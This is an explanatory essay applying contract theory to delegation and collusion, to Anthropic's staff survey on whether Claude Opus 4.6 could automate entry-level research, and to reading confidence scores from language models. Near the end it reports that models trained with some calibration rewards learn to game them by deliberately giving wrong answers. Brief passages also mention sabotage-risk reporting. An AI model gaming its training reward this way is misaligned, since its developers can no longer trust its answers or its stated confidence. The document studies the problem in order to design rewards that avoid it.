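The company must also sign up Alice before she talks to Bob. If she could make him an offer first, and he refused when her own cost was $1,000, she would turn down any fee below $1,000. The flat fee would therefore have to rise from $750 to $1,000. If she signs before she knows how Bob will respond, she agrees to a fee that covers her costs on average.

She must therefore be willing to risk a loss. Under the contract with charges, if Alice's cost is $1,000, she gains $109 when Bob accepts her offer of $875. If he refuses, she does the work, pays the $750 charge and loses $766 overall. She breaks even on average, which is enough if she is risk neutral. A more cautious person would want a premium, and someone who can't pay the $766 can't honestly sign the contract. Mookherjee therefore thinks the result suits large contractors with ample funds better than individual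 managers.

The last condition is that Alice and Bob don't make secret deals. Any arrangement that encourages Alice to use Bob also rewards her for pretending to use him. If she reports a high cost and then does the tests herself under his name, she avoids a $750 charge and can share the savings with him. If the company instead pays half of Bob's bill, every $100 of false invoices brings the two of them $50.

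When one of these conditions fails, the company eventually does better by deciding for itself as contracts become more detailed. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (1995) reports that delegation can match the best central arrangement given enough monitoring and the right order of contracting, and that these conditions are generally necessary. Without them, delegation remains more expensive by a fixed amount, however many contingencies its contracts include. Adding detail can bring the cost of the central arrangement as close as the company likes to $667, its minimum with unlimited detail, so at some point it must become cheaper than delegation. In the table, when the company can't observe Alice's work, this happens as soon as she can give two answers. The argument is less secure for secret deals, because these can also damage a central arrangement.

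### Is an offer to Bob also a message?

When Alice offers Bob $175, he can work out that her cost is $100, so her offer gives him as much information as an exact report of it. The limit on messages applied only to what she told the company, not to what she offered Bob.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari objected to the 1992 result in their 2008 draft. In the 1992 model, agents could send only a limited number of messages, but Alice could still tailor Bob's contract to her exact cost. If she has to write the offer and he has to read it before production starts, this takes time like any other message, and she can choose from only finitely many offers. The company could then put the same list of offers in its own contracts and let her choose from it. More generally, if the company can verify everyone's messages, it can copy any delegated arrangement by using the same messages and promising the same payments.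 Delegated contracting therefore can't do better than direct contracting when both may use the same communication.

In the example, the company pays $672 if it hires both people and Alice can choose among four answers. It pays the same if she can choose between only two answers but can make Bob any offer she likes. Letting her make any offer is therefore worth exactly as much to the company as letting her answer one more yes-or-no question.

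This objection applies less to the 1997 result, because the scarce resource in that model is clauses rather than time. Alice's contract with Bob has two contingencies whichever price she chooses, and the contracts she might have written add no clauses because nobody writes them. A company that had to settle Bob's terms in advance would need a separate clause for every possible price.

However, the company could wait to set Bob's terms. It could sign a contract with Alice, ask her to name a price, offer Bob that price itself and deduct the payment from her fee. Bob's contract would be just as short, and everyone would end up with the same work and money. Alice's contract would cover infinitely many prices but would need only one sentence. The 1997 result is therefore a good reason to settle Bob's terms late, when Alice knows her cost, but a weaker reason for the company to give up the right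 to contract with him. Melumad and colleagues acknowledge that other central arrangements might do better than the one they studied.

The 2008 argument also doesn't show that delegation is worse, because it assumes that the company can process unlimited information. Mookherjee and Tsumagari accept that delegated contracting may be better if the company can't.

### When agents collude

Since a company often can't prevent side deals, it might do better to authorise them by putting one agent in charge. *Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) describes a case where this works. In its model, two agents must work together, and each has a high or a low cost. Without limits on communication, a central arrangement can resist collusion, so delegation has no advantage. But if the company can keep track only of the total of the two reported costs, it can't tell which agent reported the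 high cost when the reports differ, so it has to treat the agents alike. Resisting collusion requires treating them differently, which delegation does automatically by putting one above the other.

Mookherjee objects that part of this advantage comes from an assumption about bargaining. Laffont and Martimort give the two agents equal weight in their secret deal under centralisation, but let the manager dictate terms under delegation. If the same agent makes the offer in both cases, delegation can't do better than centralisation, because a centralised company can reproduce delegation by offering the other agent an empty contract.

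The company may then do better by offering Bob a real contract. If he can refuse Alice's secret deal and still work for the company on decent terms, she has to offer him more, which makes her less inclined to underuse him. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's 2004 model, this makes delegating to one of the producers always worse when agents collude. Baliga and Sjöström's *Decentralization and Collusion* (1998) deals with hidden effort instead of hidden costs, and its agents can't be made to pay money back. According to Mookherjee, delegation is the best response to collusion in a large range of their cases, but not all.

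Many managers do none of the production themselves. Suppose a manager knows both Alice's and Bob's costs and can hire them at cost. If either could do the job, he would refuse a flat fee below the cheaper person's cost. That cost might be close to $1,000, so the company would have to pay him $1,000 to be sure of getting the work done. It would lose the competition between Alice and Bob that kept its average payment at $667.

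The manager can help if the job needs both people. Suppose a joint project is worth $1,000 to the company, and the company can cancel it if it costs too much. If the company deals with each person separately, it does best to go ahead only when their costs add up to less than $500, and it makes $42 on average. If it instead offers the manager $667 for the finished project, he accepts whenever the costs add up to less than that, and the company makes $74 on average. The company does better because the manager considers both people's work, whereas each person dealing with the company separately overstates their own cost without considering that this may cancel the other's work too.

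If nobody colluded, the company could do better still by asking the manager for the costs and making the contracts itself. But Alice and Bob could bribe him to hide low costs. Mookherjee reports that when such bribes are possible, a company with a perfectly informed manager loses nothing by letting him do the contracting. Results for less well-informed managers depend heavily on exactly what they know. Asseyer (2020), in *Collusion and delegation under information control*, finds that if the company can choose what the manager learns, it should let him deal with the agent when his budget is large or production isn't worth much.

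### Restricting what the manager may offer

The company can limit the contracts the manager may offer instead of adjusting her pay, for example by setting a maximum price for each quantity. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) work out what a principal can achieve this way. They place no limit on messages or clauses, but the manager must offer the agent a menu to choose from. Her choice of menu can reveal what she knows, so the agent's side of the arrangement must meet the ex post standard, under which he never regrets taking part or choosing as intended. A central mechanism may need to meet only the weaker Bayesian standard.

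The loss from delegation is the difference between these two standards. In the testing example the standards are the same, because Bob faces a simple price and accepts if his cost is below it, whatever he knows about Alice. This helps explain why delegation could match the central arrangement in that example when detail was unlimited.

When Alice and Bob jointly own some equipment and one must buy the other out, the result can depend on who sets the terms. If their shares are similar enough, a central mechanism can always give the equipment to whoever values it more, without outside money. Thereze and Vaidya prove that if one owner must make the offer, no restriction on the offers can guarantee this outcome without outside money, whatever the owners' shares. A subsidy can make it possible, and the amount needed depends on which owner makes the offer.

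## Staff judgements of AI capability and risk

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that can write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under its safety policy, the company first had to judge whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model that can do this might speed up AI research so much that Anthropic's methods of managing risk could no longer keep up. For any model that crosses this threshold, called AI R&D-4, the company therefore requires strong security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

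Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle the question for Opus 4.6, because the model had passed most of them. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it made one program run 427 times faster, when a 300-fold speedup was supposed to represent 40 hours of expert work. On a set of small research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the designer considered equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 of its technical staff.

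### Sixteen people and one question

In the survey, Anthropic asked whether it could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents had to allow for improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and act, and to say whether the probability was above 50%. Their first answers were:

| Answer | Respondents |
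|---|---|
| Unlikely, even after three months of improvements | 11 |
| Likely after three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

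The principal is the company's leadership, and each respondent is an agent with three possible messages. Anthropic expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers from most or all areas of the company, but it set no rule in advance for turning the answers into a decision, so the survey was a protocol without a full mechanism. The answers were also cheap talk if nobody was paid for accuracy.

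Beyond the final count, the system card reports that some respondents thought the model would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding. Respondents estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They also said that it lacked "taste", lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. But in its February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", Anthropic summarised the answers to the main question by stating that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

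### METR's objections

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, criticises the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who ticked it might have put the chance at 0.1% or at 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

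The survey's wording may also have encouraged people to answer "unlikely". According to its opening line, the survey was one of the main inputs into whether the company would rule out the next safety level. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

It also called the follow-up a minor problem, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. Even without pressure, following up with only the five could lower the number of yeses but not raise it. Suppose four of the 16 believe the model qualifies, and each respondent has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average,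 3.2 of the believers and 2.4 of the others will say yes. If the company then corrects every mistaken yes, it ends up with an average of 3.2 yeses instead of 4, because it never speaks to the believers who said no by mistake.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR objected that the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. This objection appeared in METR's review of the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. METR dropped it from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also expected Anthropic to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, since the Risk Report had left out the word "modest".

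In conclusions published on 8 May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a key field of research.

By then the three months in the survey question had also passed. There is no sign in the public record that the "unlikely" answers were wrong, but this is only weak evidence of what probability the respondents should have given. If the right probability had been 40%, there would still have been a 60% chance of nothing happening.

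### What sixteen noes can support

If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random from a large staff and all had said no, the upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes would be 17% at 95% confidence. At that share, the chance of 16 noes is 0.83^16, or about 5%. Leaving out the person who never answered raises the limit to 18%. If we use the first answers instead, five yeses out of 16 are consistent with anywhere from 11% to 59% of staff saying yes.

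These limits are optimistic, because the respondents were not a random sample. They also work for the same company and may have drawn on the same tests and conversations, so their 16 answers contain less information than 16 independent answers would.

The 17% is also not the probability that the model qualifies. If every employee put that probability at 40%, all of them would tick "unlikely", and the share answering yes would be zero. Respondents were also asked about their own areas of work, so if the model could replace researchers in one area out of ten, a tenth of the staff might correctly say yes even though the model was far from automating the role throughout the company.

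To estimate the probability that the model qualifies, the company has to consider how likely the staff's answers would be if it did. Suppose the company starts with a probability of 10%, and staff always say no about a model that doesn't qualify. If the model does qualify, there is a 10% chance that everyone misses it for the same reason, and otherwise at least one person notices. By Bayes' rule, a unanimous no lowers the company's probability to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If the chance of a shared mistake is 30%, the result is 3.2%. Adding a thousand respondents who would all make the same mistake wouldn't change either figure.

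In the program-speedup task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Staff who had used only the standard setup could plausibly all have underestimated what three months of work on scaffolding could achieve. METR was especially sceptical of such estimates from people who had spent little time with a model. The Risk Report adds that some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

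### Asking for a number or a date

One bit is enough when the question uses the same threshold as the decision, but 50% is a strange threshold for establishing that a risk is very low. Suppose extra precautions cost $1 million, and going without them costs $5 million if the model qualifies. The precautions are then worthwhile if the probability that the model qualifies is above 20%. If every probability was equally likely beforehand, an answer of "below 50%" leaves an average probability of 25%. The company should therefore take the precautions whichever answer it gets, so the survey is useless for this decision even if staff are perfectly informed and honest.

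Anthropic took a precaution without waiting for a clear answer by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The report served as the written case required for a model over the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports for later frontier models so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. When a precaution is easy to take, taking it is often better than trying to improve the survey.

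If the company does need the answer, asking each person for a percentage is a small change with a large benefit. Suppose 15 people say 1% and one says 60%. The average is 4.7%, and a yes/no survey would record one yes. If all 16 say 5%, the average is slightly higher, but the survey would record no yeses. Percentages also show whether one person disagrees strongly with the rest, in which case the company should find out what that person knows. Most people's forecasts lose little accuracy when rounded into about seven ranges, so a short list of ranges would work nearly as well if it included some narrow ones near zero.

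A survey could ask whether replacement is more likely than not within three months, within six and within twelve. Anyone who says yes for one horizon should say yes for the longer ones, so there are only four consistent sets of answers. The answers help a company decide how soon to have safeguards ready. But someone who says yes only for twelve months might put the chance within three months at 1% or at 30%. To learn about the early risk, the company could also ask respondents for the earliest date by which they think the chance reaches 5%.

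If the horizon were extended to a year, the question would have to specify what may change during that time. Anthropic asked about Opus 4.6 with better scaffolding, so a longer horizon would allow more time to improve the tools around that model. Many people would probably also consider its successors, and Anthropic would then be averaging answers to two different questions.

Paying for accuracy is harder because the company may stop improving an old model's scaffolding once it has a better model. Nobody would then find out whether the replacement would have worked. The company could instead take bets on a result it will observe, such as whether the model can complete a week-long project by a certain date to the satisfaction of reviewers who don't know who did the work. This would reward honest forecasts about the project, but staff would still have to judge how much one project reveals about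 a whole job.

### When people don't know the answer

A finer scale helps only if respondents know something that the old scale could not express. METR doubted that they did because of a trial it had run in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

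These developers could give any percentage. Rounding their estimates to the nearest ten points would have changed each by at most five points, while the average estimate was wrong by 39 points. More answer options would have helped METR see precisely what the developers believed, but not how fast they were working.

The trial gives reason to doubt self-estimates in general, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6. The developers overestimated how much AI helped them. They were also judging tasks they had just done, whereas respondents to the Anthropic survey were predicting what a model could do with tools that did not yet exist.

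METR's update in early 2026 pointed towards a speedup with newer tools, but METR considered the new measurements unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI helped most with those tasks, the experiment would underestimate its benefits. These problems make it hard to replace self-estimates with experiments now, when the estimates matter most.

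Anthropic's own productivity figures need the same caution. In February, the median respondent reported a gain of 100%, which means working twice as fast. In August, according to Webull, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. These can both be true if respondents, asked for one number, thought mainly about the part of the job where they noticed the difference. If AI doubles a researcher's speed on 60% of her work and does nothing for the rest, the whole job takes 70% as long, so she is only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

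### From one model to the next

Anthropic had already changed the survey for Opus 4.6 by including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Surveys for previous models had concentrated on power users. It explained that the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model don't know it well enough to judge. Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey gave more modest productivity estimates than those in the earlier surveys, though the change in sample may explain some of the difference.

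Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one of them thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. The change from 0 of 16 to 1 of 18 is almost no evidence about progress. If exactly one of the 34 respondents was always going to say yes, there was a 53% chance that this person would be in the second group. Asking each person for a percentage and averaging the answers would track change much better, provided that the company asked the same question of similar people.

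In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic was asking the wrong question of its results. One commenter reads him as saying that the company should ask whether the results are consistent with Mythos being able to replace an entry-level researcher, and that he thinks they are. The calculation with Bayes' rule makes the same comparison. "No" answers are strong evidence only if staff would probably have said yes about a model that could do the job.

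The survey is no longer the main focus. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos card, reports that this version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. For Mythos, the company also measured how quickly its models were improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the card, reports that recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research rather than to AI, but was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

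This measure is continuous, so it can show a trend long before a model reaches any threshold. Staff don't have to estimate the speed of progress, but they still have to judge what caused it. If they can't tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI, the interpretation of the graph will depend on their opinions, as the survey results did.

For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic again used a capability trajectory, along with internal measures. In its August Risk Report, the company raised its rating of automated research risk from "very low" to "low". It also said it was less confident that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating.

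### Staff with a stake in the answer

Some employees may own shares in their company or want to release a model after months of work on it. Others may fear the technology and want more precautions than their employer does. The Anthropic survey opened with an explanation of its purpose, so respondents could take such preferences into account when they answered.

Suppose again that precautions are worthwhile for the company above 20%, and that every probability was equally likely beforehand. If staff know the probability but want the precautions only above 30%, they will say no whenever it is below 30%. The company can still act on their answers, because the probability averages 15% after a no, which is below the company's 20% threshold. But it will skip worthwhile precautions when the probability is between 20% and 30%, which costs it $25,000 on average. If staff want the precautions only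 above 50%, the probability averages 25% after a no, and the company should ignore the answer. Honest staff answering a question with its threshold at 50% produced the same result, so an outside observer may be unable to tell a biased respondent from a badly placed threshold.

Adding more respondents doesn't help if they are all biased in the same direction. If some want to release quickly and others want to slow down, their biases may partly cancel in an average, but the company would need to know the mix of views to correct for any remaining bias.

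Staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 probably had little temptation to answer falsely. Each was one of 16 people, so no single answer had much influence on the result. The company had decided to write the sabotage report whatever the survey showed, and it already had the required security, so a yes would not obviously have delayed the release. The temptation would be much stronger if a few answers could stop a launch. A company that gives its survey more weight should therefore make it more resistant to bias, for example by having someone outside the product teams collect the answers anonymously.

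### Could someone else make the decision?

If a short survey loses so much of what people know, a natural alternative is to let the informed people decide. The theory was not developed for judgements about AI capability, so what follows is an inference from its premises.

The strict advantage of letting agents choose their own output doesn't carry over to staff judgements. In that result, each agent's private number is her own cost, her output is separate from everyone else's, and the company can observe that output and pay for it. An employee who thinks Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher has a belief about a fact that affects everyone. The company makes a single release decision, and it may never observe the outcome that would show whether she was right.

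When staff and the company have similar interests, letting staff decide can still be better than asking them for a report, but mainly when the decision is how much to do. The company gains nothing by handing over a yes/no decision. In the last example, staff who want precautions above 30% would make the same choices themselves as they bring about through their answers, so the cost is $25,000 either way. If staff want precautions only above 50%, letting them decide costs $225,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for ignoring them and always taking precautions.

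A company could more sensibly give teams authority over smaller choices that depend on details too fine for a survey to capture. A team that works with the model every day could choose how much extra testing to do, or which internal systems to keep the model away from. These choices have many possible options and mostly affect the team's own work. The company would still need to set a minimum, since a team under deadline pressure might test or restrict the model too little.

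Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release than a company's staff, but they also know less. For its review, METR received the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but it did not run the survey. Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review, though it made no redactions and allowed METR to say publicly that the review was taking place. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to block its product, and the company may share less if it expects to be blocked.

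The arrangement was stronger for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment that METR began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the companies had no editorial control, which protects its conclusions, but they could keep their non-public evidence for those conclusions out of the public report.

Neither arrangement gives an evaluator authority over a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a section on external review, but Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the vetoes over major capability advances. The trust may request an outside review of the August Risk Report. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not, and urged it to at least request one next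 time.

Giving an outside evaluator authority over the evidence would fit the premises better than giving it authority over the release. The evaluator could write the survey questions, collect the answers and decide whether the company may describe a capability as "ruled out". Everyone could see whether the company had kept to this arrangement, and the evaluator would not need to know what a delay would cost. The company would still decide what to do about a capability that had not been ruled out. With Opus 4.6, such an evaluator might have accepted that the risk was very low but refused to accept a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%" as the main evidence.

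## Confidence and scores read from language models

A company with thousands of test reports can't ask 16 specialists about each one. It may instead have a language model grade each report from 1 to 5, or answer a question and state its confidence. The model still replies with one of a limited set of messages, but the company can sometimes also see the probabilities it assigned to the possible replies.

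A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. Suppose a model grades two reports by how serious a problem they describe. For report A, it gives the token "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1. For report B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the software always picks the most likely token, both reports get a 4. But the average grade, weighted by probability, is 4.1 for A and 4.4 for B, so a company with time to follow up only one report has some reason to choose B.

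### Three ways to read an answer

The simplest way to get a score or confidence from a language model is to read the number it writes, such as a grade of 4 or a stated confidence of 95%. This works with any interface that returns text.

If the interface returns token probabilities, the company can also use a single call to see how the model splits probability between 4 and 5. But some widely used commercial interfaces don't return them, as Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*.

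The company can instead ask the same question many times and look at the spread of answers. The software then has to pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, because always picking the most likely token would give the same answer every time. Repeating the question also takes more tokens than asking for a stated confidence. With the open model Qwen3-32B, four repeated answers took four times as many tokens as asking for the answer alone, while asking for a stated confidence took 1.7 times as many.

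A token's probability measures how likely the model is to give an answer, which may be very different from how likely the answer is to be right. A model that always makes the same mistake gives its wrong answer a probability near 1, and its answers all agree when the question is repeated.

The probabilities are also less informative if the model writes out its reasoning before it grades. One run of reasoning may lead to a 4, which then gets a probability of 0.99, even though another run would have led to a 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in GPT-4o. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 when the model graded a text immediately and 0.039 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The company has to rerun the reasoning to see the rest of the spread.

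### How many repeated answers are enough?

If the company can't see the probabilities for reports A and B, it can ask for several grades of each and compare the averages.

| Grades per report | B has the higher average | Tie | A has the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 92% | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

A single grade has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for B. With n grades of each report, the standard error of the difference is √(0.33/n). The true difference is 0.3, so the company needs about 15 grades of each report to make the difference twice its standard error. If the averages were 4.10 and 4.13, it would need about 900 of each.

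Averaging more grades brings the company's estimate closer to the model's own average, which may be wrong. Suppose careful human readers would give B an average of 4.1, and the model's average is 0.3 higher because it grades long reports too high. The mean squared error of the average of n grades is then 0.3² + 0.24/n. It falls from 0.33 with one grade to 0.114 with ten, but never below 0.09. Using several models doesn't remove this bias if they all grade long reports too high.

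Changing the question can remove some biases. When a model chooses the better of two texts, its answer may depend on which comes first, so researchers often ask twice and swap the order. Suppose the model prefers A with probability 0.9 in one order and B with probability 0.6 in the other. Counting only the likeliest answer from each order gives a tie, but averaging the probabilities favours A by 0.65 to 0.35. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the preferred choice 56.7% of the time when they combined its likeliest answers, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first.

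### Models use few of the numbers available

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 answers, but models rarely use most of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,136 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different confidence values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those. The average information in a stated confidence was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, less than the 2 bits it would contain if a model used just four values equally often.

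The models also favored round numbers on scales with unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 possible answers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave answers clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. On this scale, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better by their measure. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means no loss of information. This is modest evidence for the shorter scale, because the gains are small and both parts of the measure come from splitting the same confidence figures at a threshold.

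Having few distinct confidence values matters most when a company wants to accept confident answers and have people check the rest. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. When the researchers set aside the least confident 23.6% of answers, the remainder were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, they had to set aside 39.7%, because no threshold lay in between.

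Weighting each possible digit by its token probability gave finer values. Suppose the model writes "95", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The first digit then averages 8.7 and the second 4, so the confidence becomes 87 + 4 = 91. This treats the digits as independent, which is only roughly true. The method produced 630 distinct values, and setting aside 28.1% of the reviews was enough to reach 98%. It requires an interface that returns token probabilities.

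A model can also state its confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, gives a prompt with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. This makes the cells explicit, but 91% and 99.9% both fall in the top one. Numbers aren't necessarily finer in practice. In a test on machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found that two models stated only multiples of 0.1, so the numerical scale had at most 11 levels, compared with six on the verbal scale.

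A company that uses words can check whether a model uses them consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which a model turns a number into a phrase and then back into a number. If the result is far from the starting number, the model may be using too few values, or its two translations may disagree.

### Is stated confidence better calibrated than token probability?

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. An error of 0.2 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

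Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the readings on four classification tasks. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on the same questions for several models, including the small Gemma-3-4B, which got only 16% of its answers right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model with rewards for correct answers only and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

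| Study and model | Error of stated confidence | Error of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Gemma-3-4B | 0.783 | 0.497 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B after training | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Neither reading is always better, and no model in the table had an error small enough for a company to treat either figure as a probability. Four repeated answers did no better in the first study, with an error of 0.296. Weighting the digits produced many more values but barely changed the error of stated confidence (0.234), so a finer scale is not necessarily better calibrated.

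A company with a record of a model's past answers can adjust the model's stated confidence, as it can with overconfident people. In Dai and Wang's tests, for example, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it stated 95%. But this correction can't help if the model states much the same confidence for right and wrong answers. In the HotpotQA test, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 50% of the time (counting ties as half), which is no better than chance. The figure for token probability was 72%, so token probability was more useful in that test, even though its calibration error was almost the same.

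The confidence a model reports can also change from one call to the next. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked for a confidence repeatedly on the same question. For Claude, the average standard deviation was 0.021 on one set of questions and 0.127 on another. Averaging four answers would reduce the larger value to about 0.064 if the answers varied independently.

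### Do finer grading scales improve agreement with people?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that 12 graduate students and six models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. It measured agreement between the students' average grades and the models' with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and falls if one group gives consistently higher grades. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

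The experiment varied the range of the grading scale, but graders could use fractions on every scale, so it doesn't show that having fewer possible grades is better. A grade of 3.7 out of 5 is as fine as 74 out of 100. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six kinds of task, 0–10 on judging open-ended answers, and 0–100 on judging whether sentences had similar meanings. The choice of model mattered more than the range. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students ranged from 0.596 for the weakest model to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

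Wang and colleagues varied the number of grades a model could give. Their models graded both texts in 2,985 pairs, each with one text already marked as better. The researchers gave a model one point when it graded the better text higher and half a point when it gave both texts the same grade.

| How they read GPT-4o's grade | Accuracy with 9 grades | Accuracy with 99 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest grade | 84.0% | 81.7% |
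| Average, rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Average, not rounded | 88.0% | 86.7% |

When the researchers used the most likely grade, a scale of 99 grades produced slightly more ties than a scale of nine. The extra grades helped only when the researchers calculated the average before rounding. A company that can see the token probabilities therefore gains more from averaging over a short scale than from asking for a grade on a long one. Across all the models and settings tested, the average beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. These models date from 2024 and wrote at most a brief explanation, so the gain may be smaller for models that reason at length.

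### Training as the counterpart of payment

Developers can reward a model for giving honest probabilities during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For questions with known answers, developers often give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then scores no lower than no answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

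Damani and colleagues subtracted a quadratic penalty from the model's reward. If the model states a confidence of q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the same quadratic rule that would make the specialist report an exact number, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability p of being right. That expected reward is p².

Unlike the specialist, who couldn't affect the test, a model chooses the answer that it rates. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. With the penalty alone, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.6 loses 0.24 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of zero loses nothing, so training would favour nonsense. Adding 1 for a right answer fixes this, because the best answer then scores 0.36 on average and the absurd one still scores zero.

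The fix doesn't work with every scoring rule. If the penalty is logarithmic, the best answer earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so a nonsense answer again earns more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to exploit such rewards on practical datasets by giving wrong answers to some questions.

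Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards avoid the problem. Each is a sum of bets at different thresholds, plus fixed amounts that are at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. The developer can choose the stakes, and one of their schemes sets higher stakes at high thresholds. Its penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 3.6, compared with 0.98 under the quadratic rule. Schemes of this kind tended to make models less confident. If the model may state only certain values, such as whole percentages, the best one to state is always the next one above or below the true probability.

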